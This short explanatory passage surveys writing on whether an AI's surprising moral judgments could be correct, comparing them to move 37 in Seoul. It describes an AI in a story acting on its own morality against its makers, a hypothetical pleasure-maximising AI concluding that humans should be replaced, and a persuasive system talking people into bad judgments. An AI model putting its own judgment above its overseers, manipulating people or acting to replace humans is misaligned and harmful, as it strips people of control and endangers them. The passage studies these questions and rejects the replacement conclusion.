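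An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, responds to the worry that AI systems pursuing the good might produce a future alien to human values. It argues that values will change enormously over long periods anyway, and that on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what people would want after ideal reflection. If so, a correct but surprising moral judgment should seem less alien to people as they think it over. They could look for this change as a sign that the judgment is correct, although a persuasive system could also talk them into a bad one.

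The people in charge of an AI system may have reasons not to check whether its moral judgments are right. In the short story *Moral Reality Check*, a researcher is studying a possible "failure mode" in which an AI system learns morality from human writing and uses it to act more morally than its makers. When a colleague can't see the problem, the researcher replies that, compared with such a system, "we might be the baddies". Commentators in Seoul had no stake in whether move 37 was a mistake, but a company whose system condemned its business would have a strong interest in calling the judgment a bug.

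*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives an example of a surprising judgment. A very powerful system that aimed only to maximise pleasure might conclude that humans use too much space and energy and should be replaced with AIs. Nearly everyone would call this a monstrous error. A defender could reply that professionals also took move 37 for an error, and that the conclusion follows from the system's premise. But the commentators in Seoul only had to wait for the end of the game to see whether they were right, whereas carrying out this advice would kill everyone who might later have judged it.
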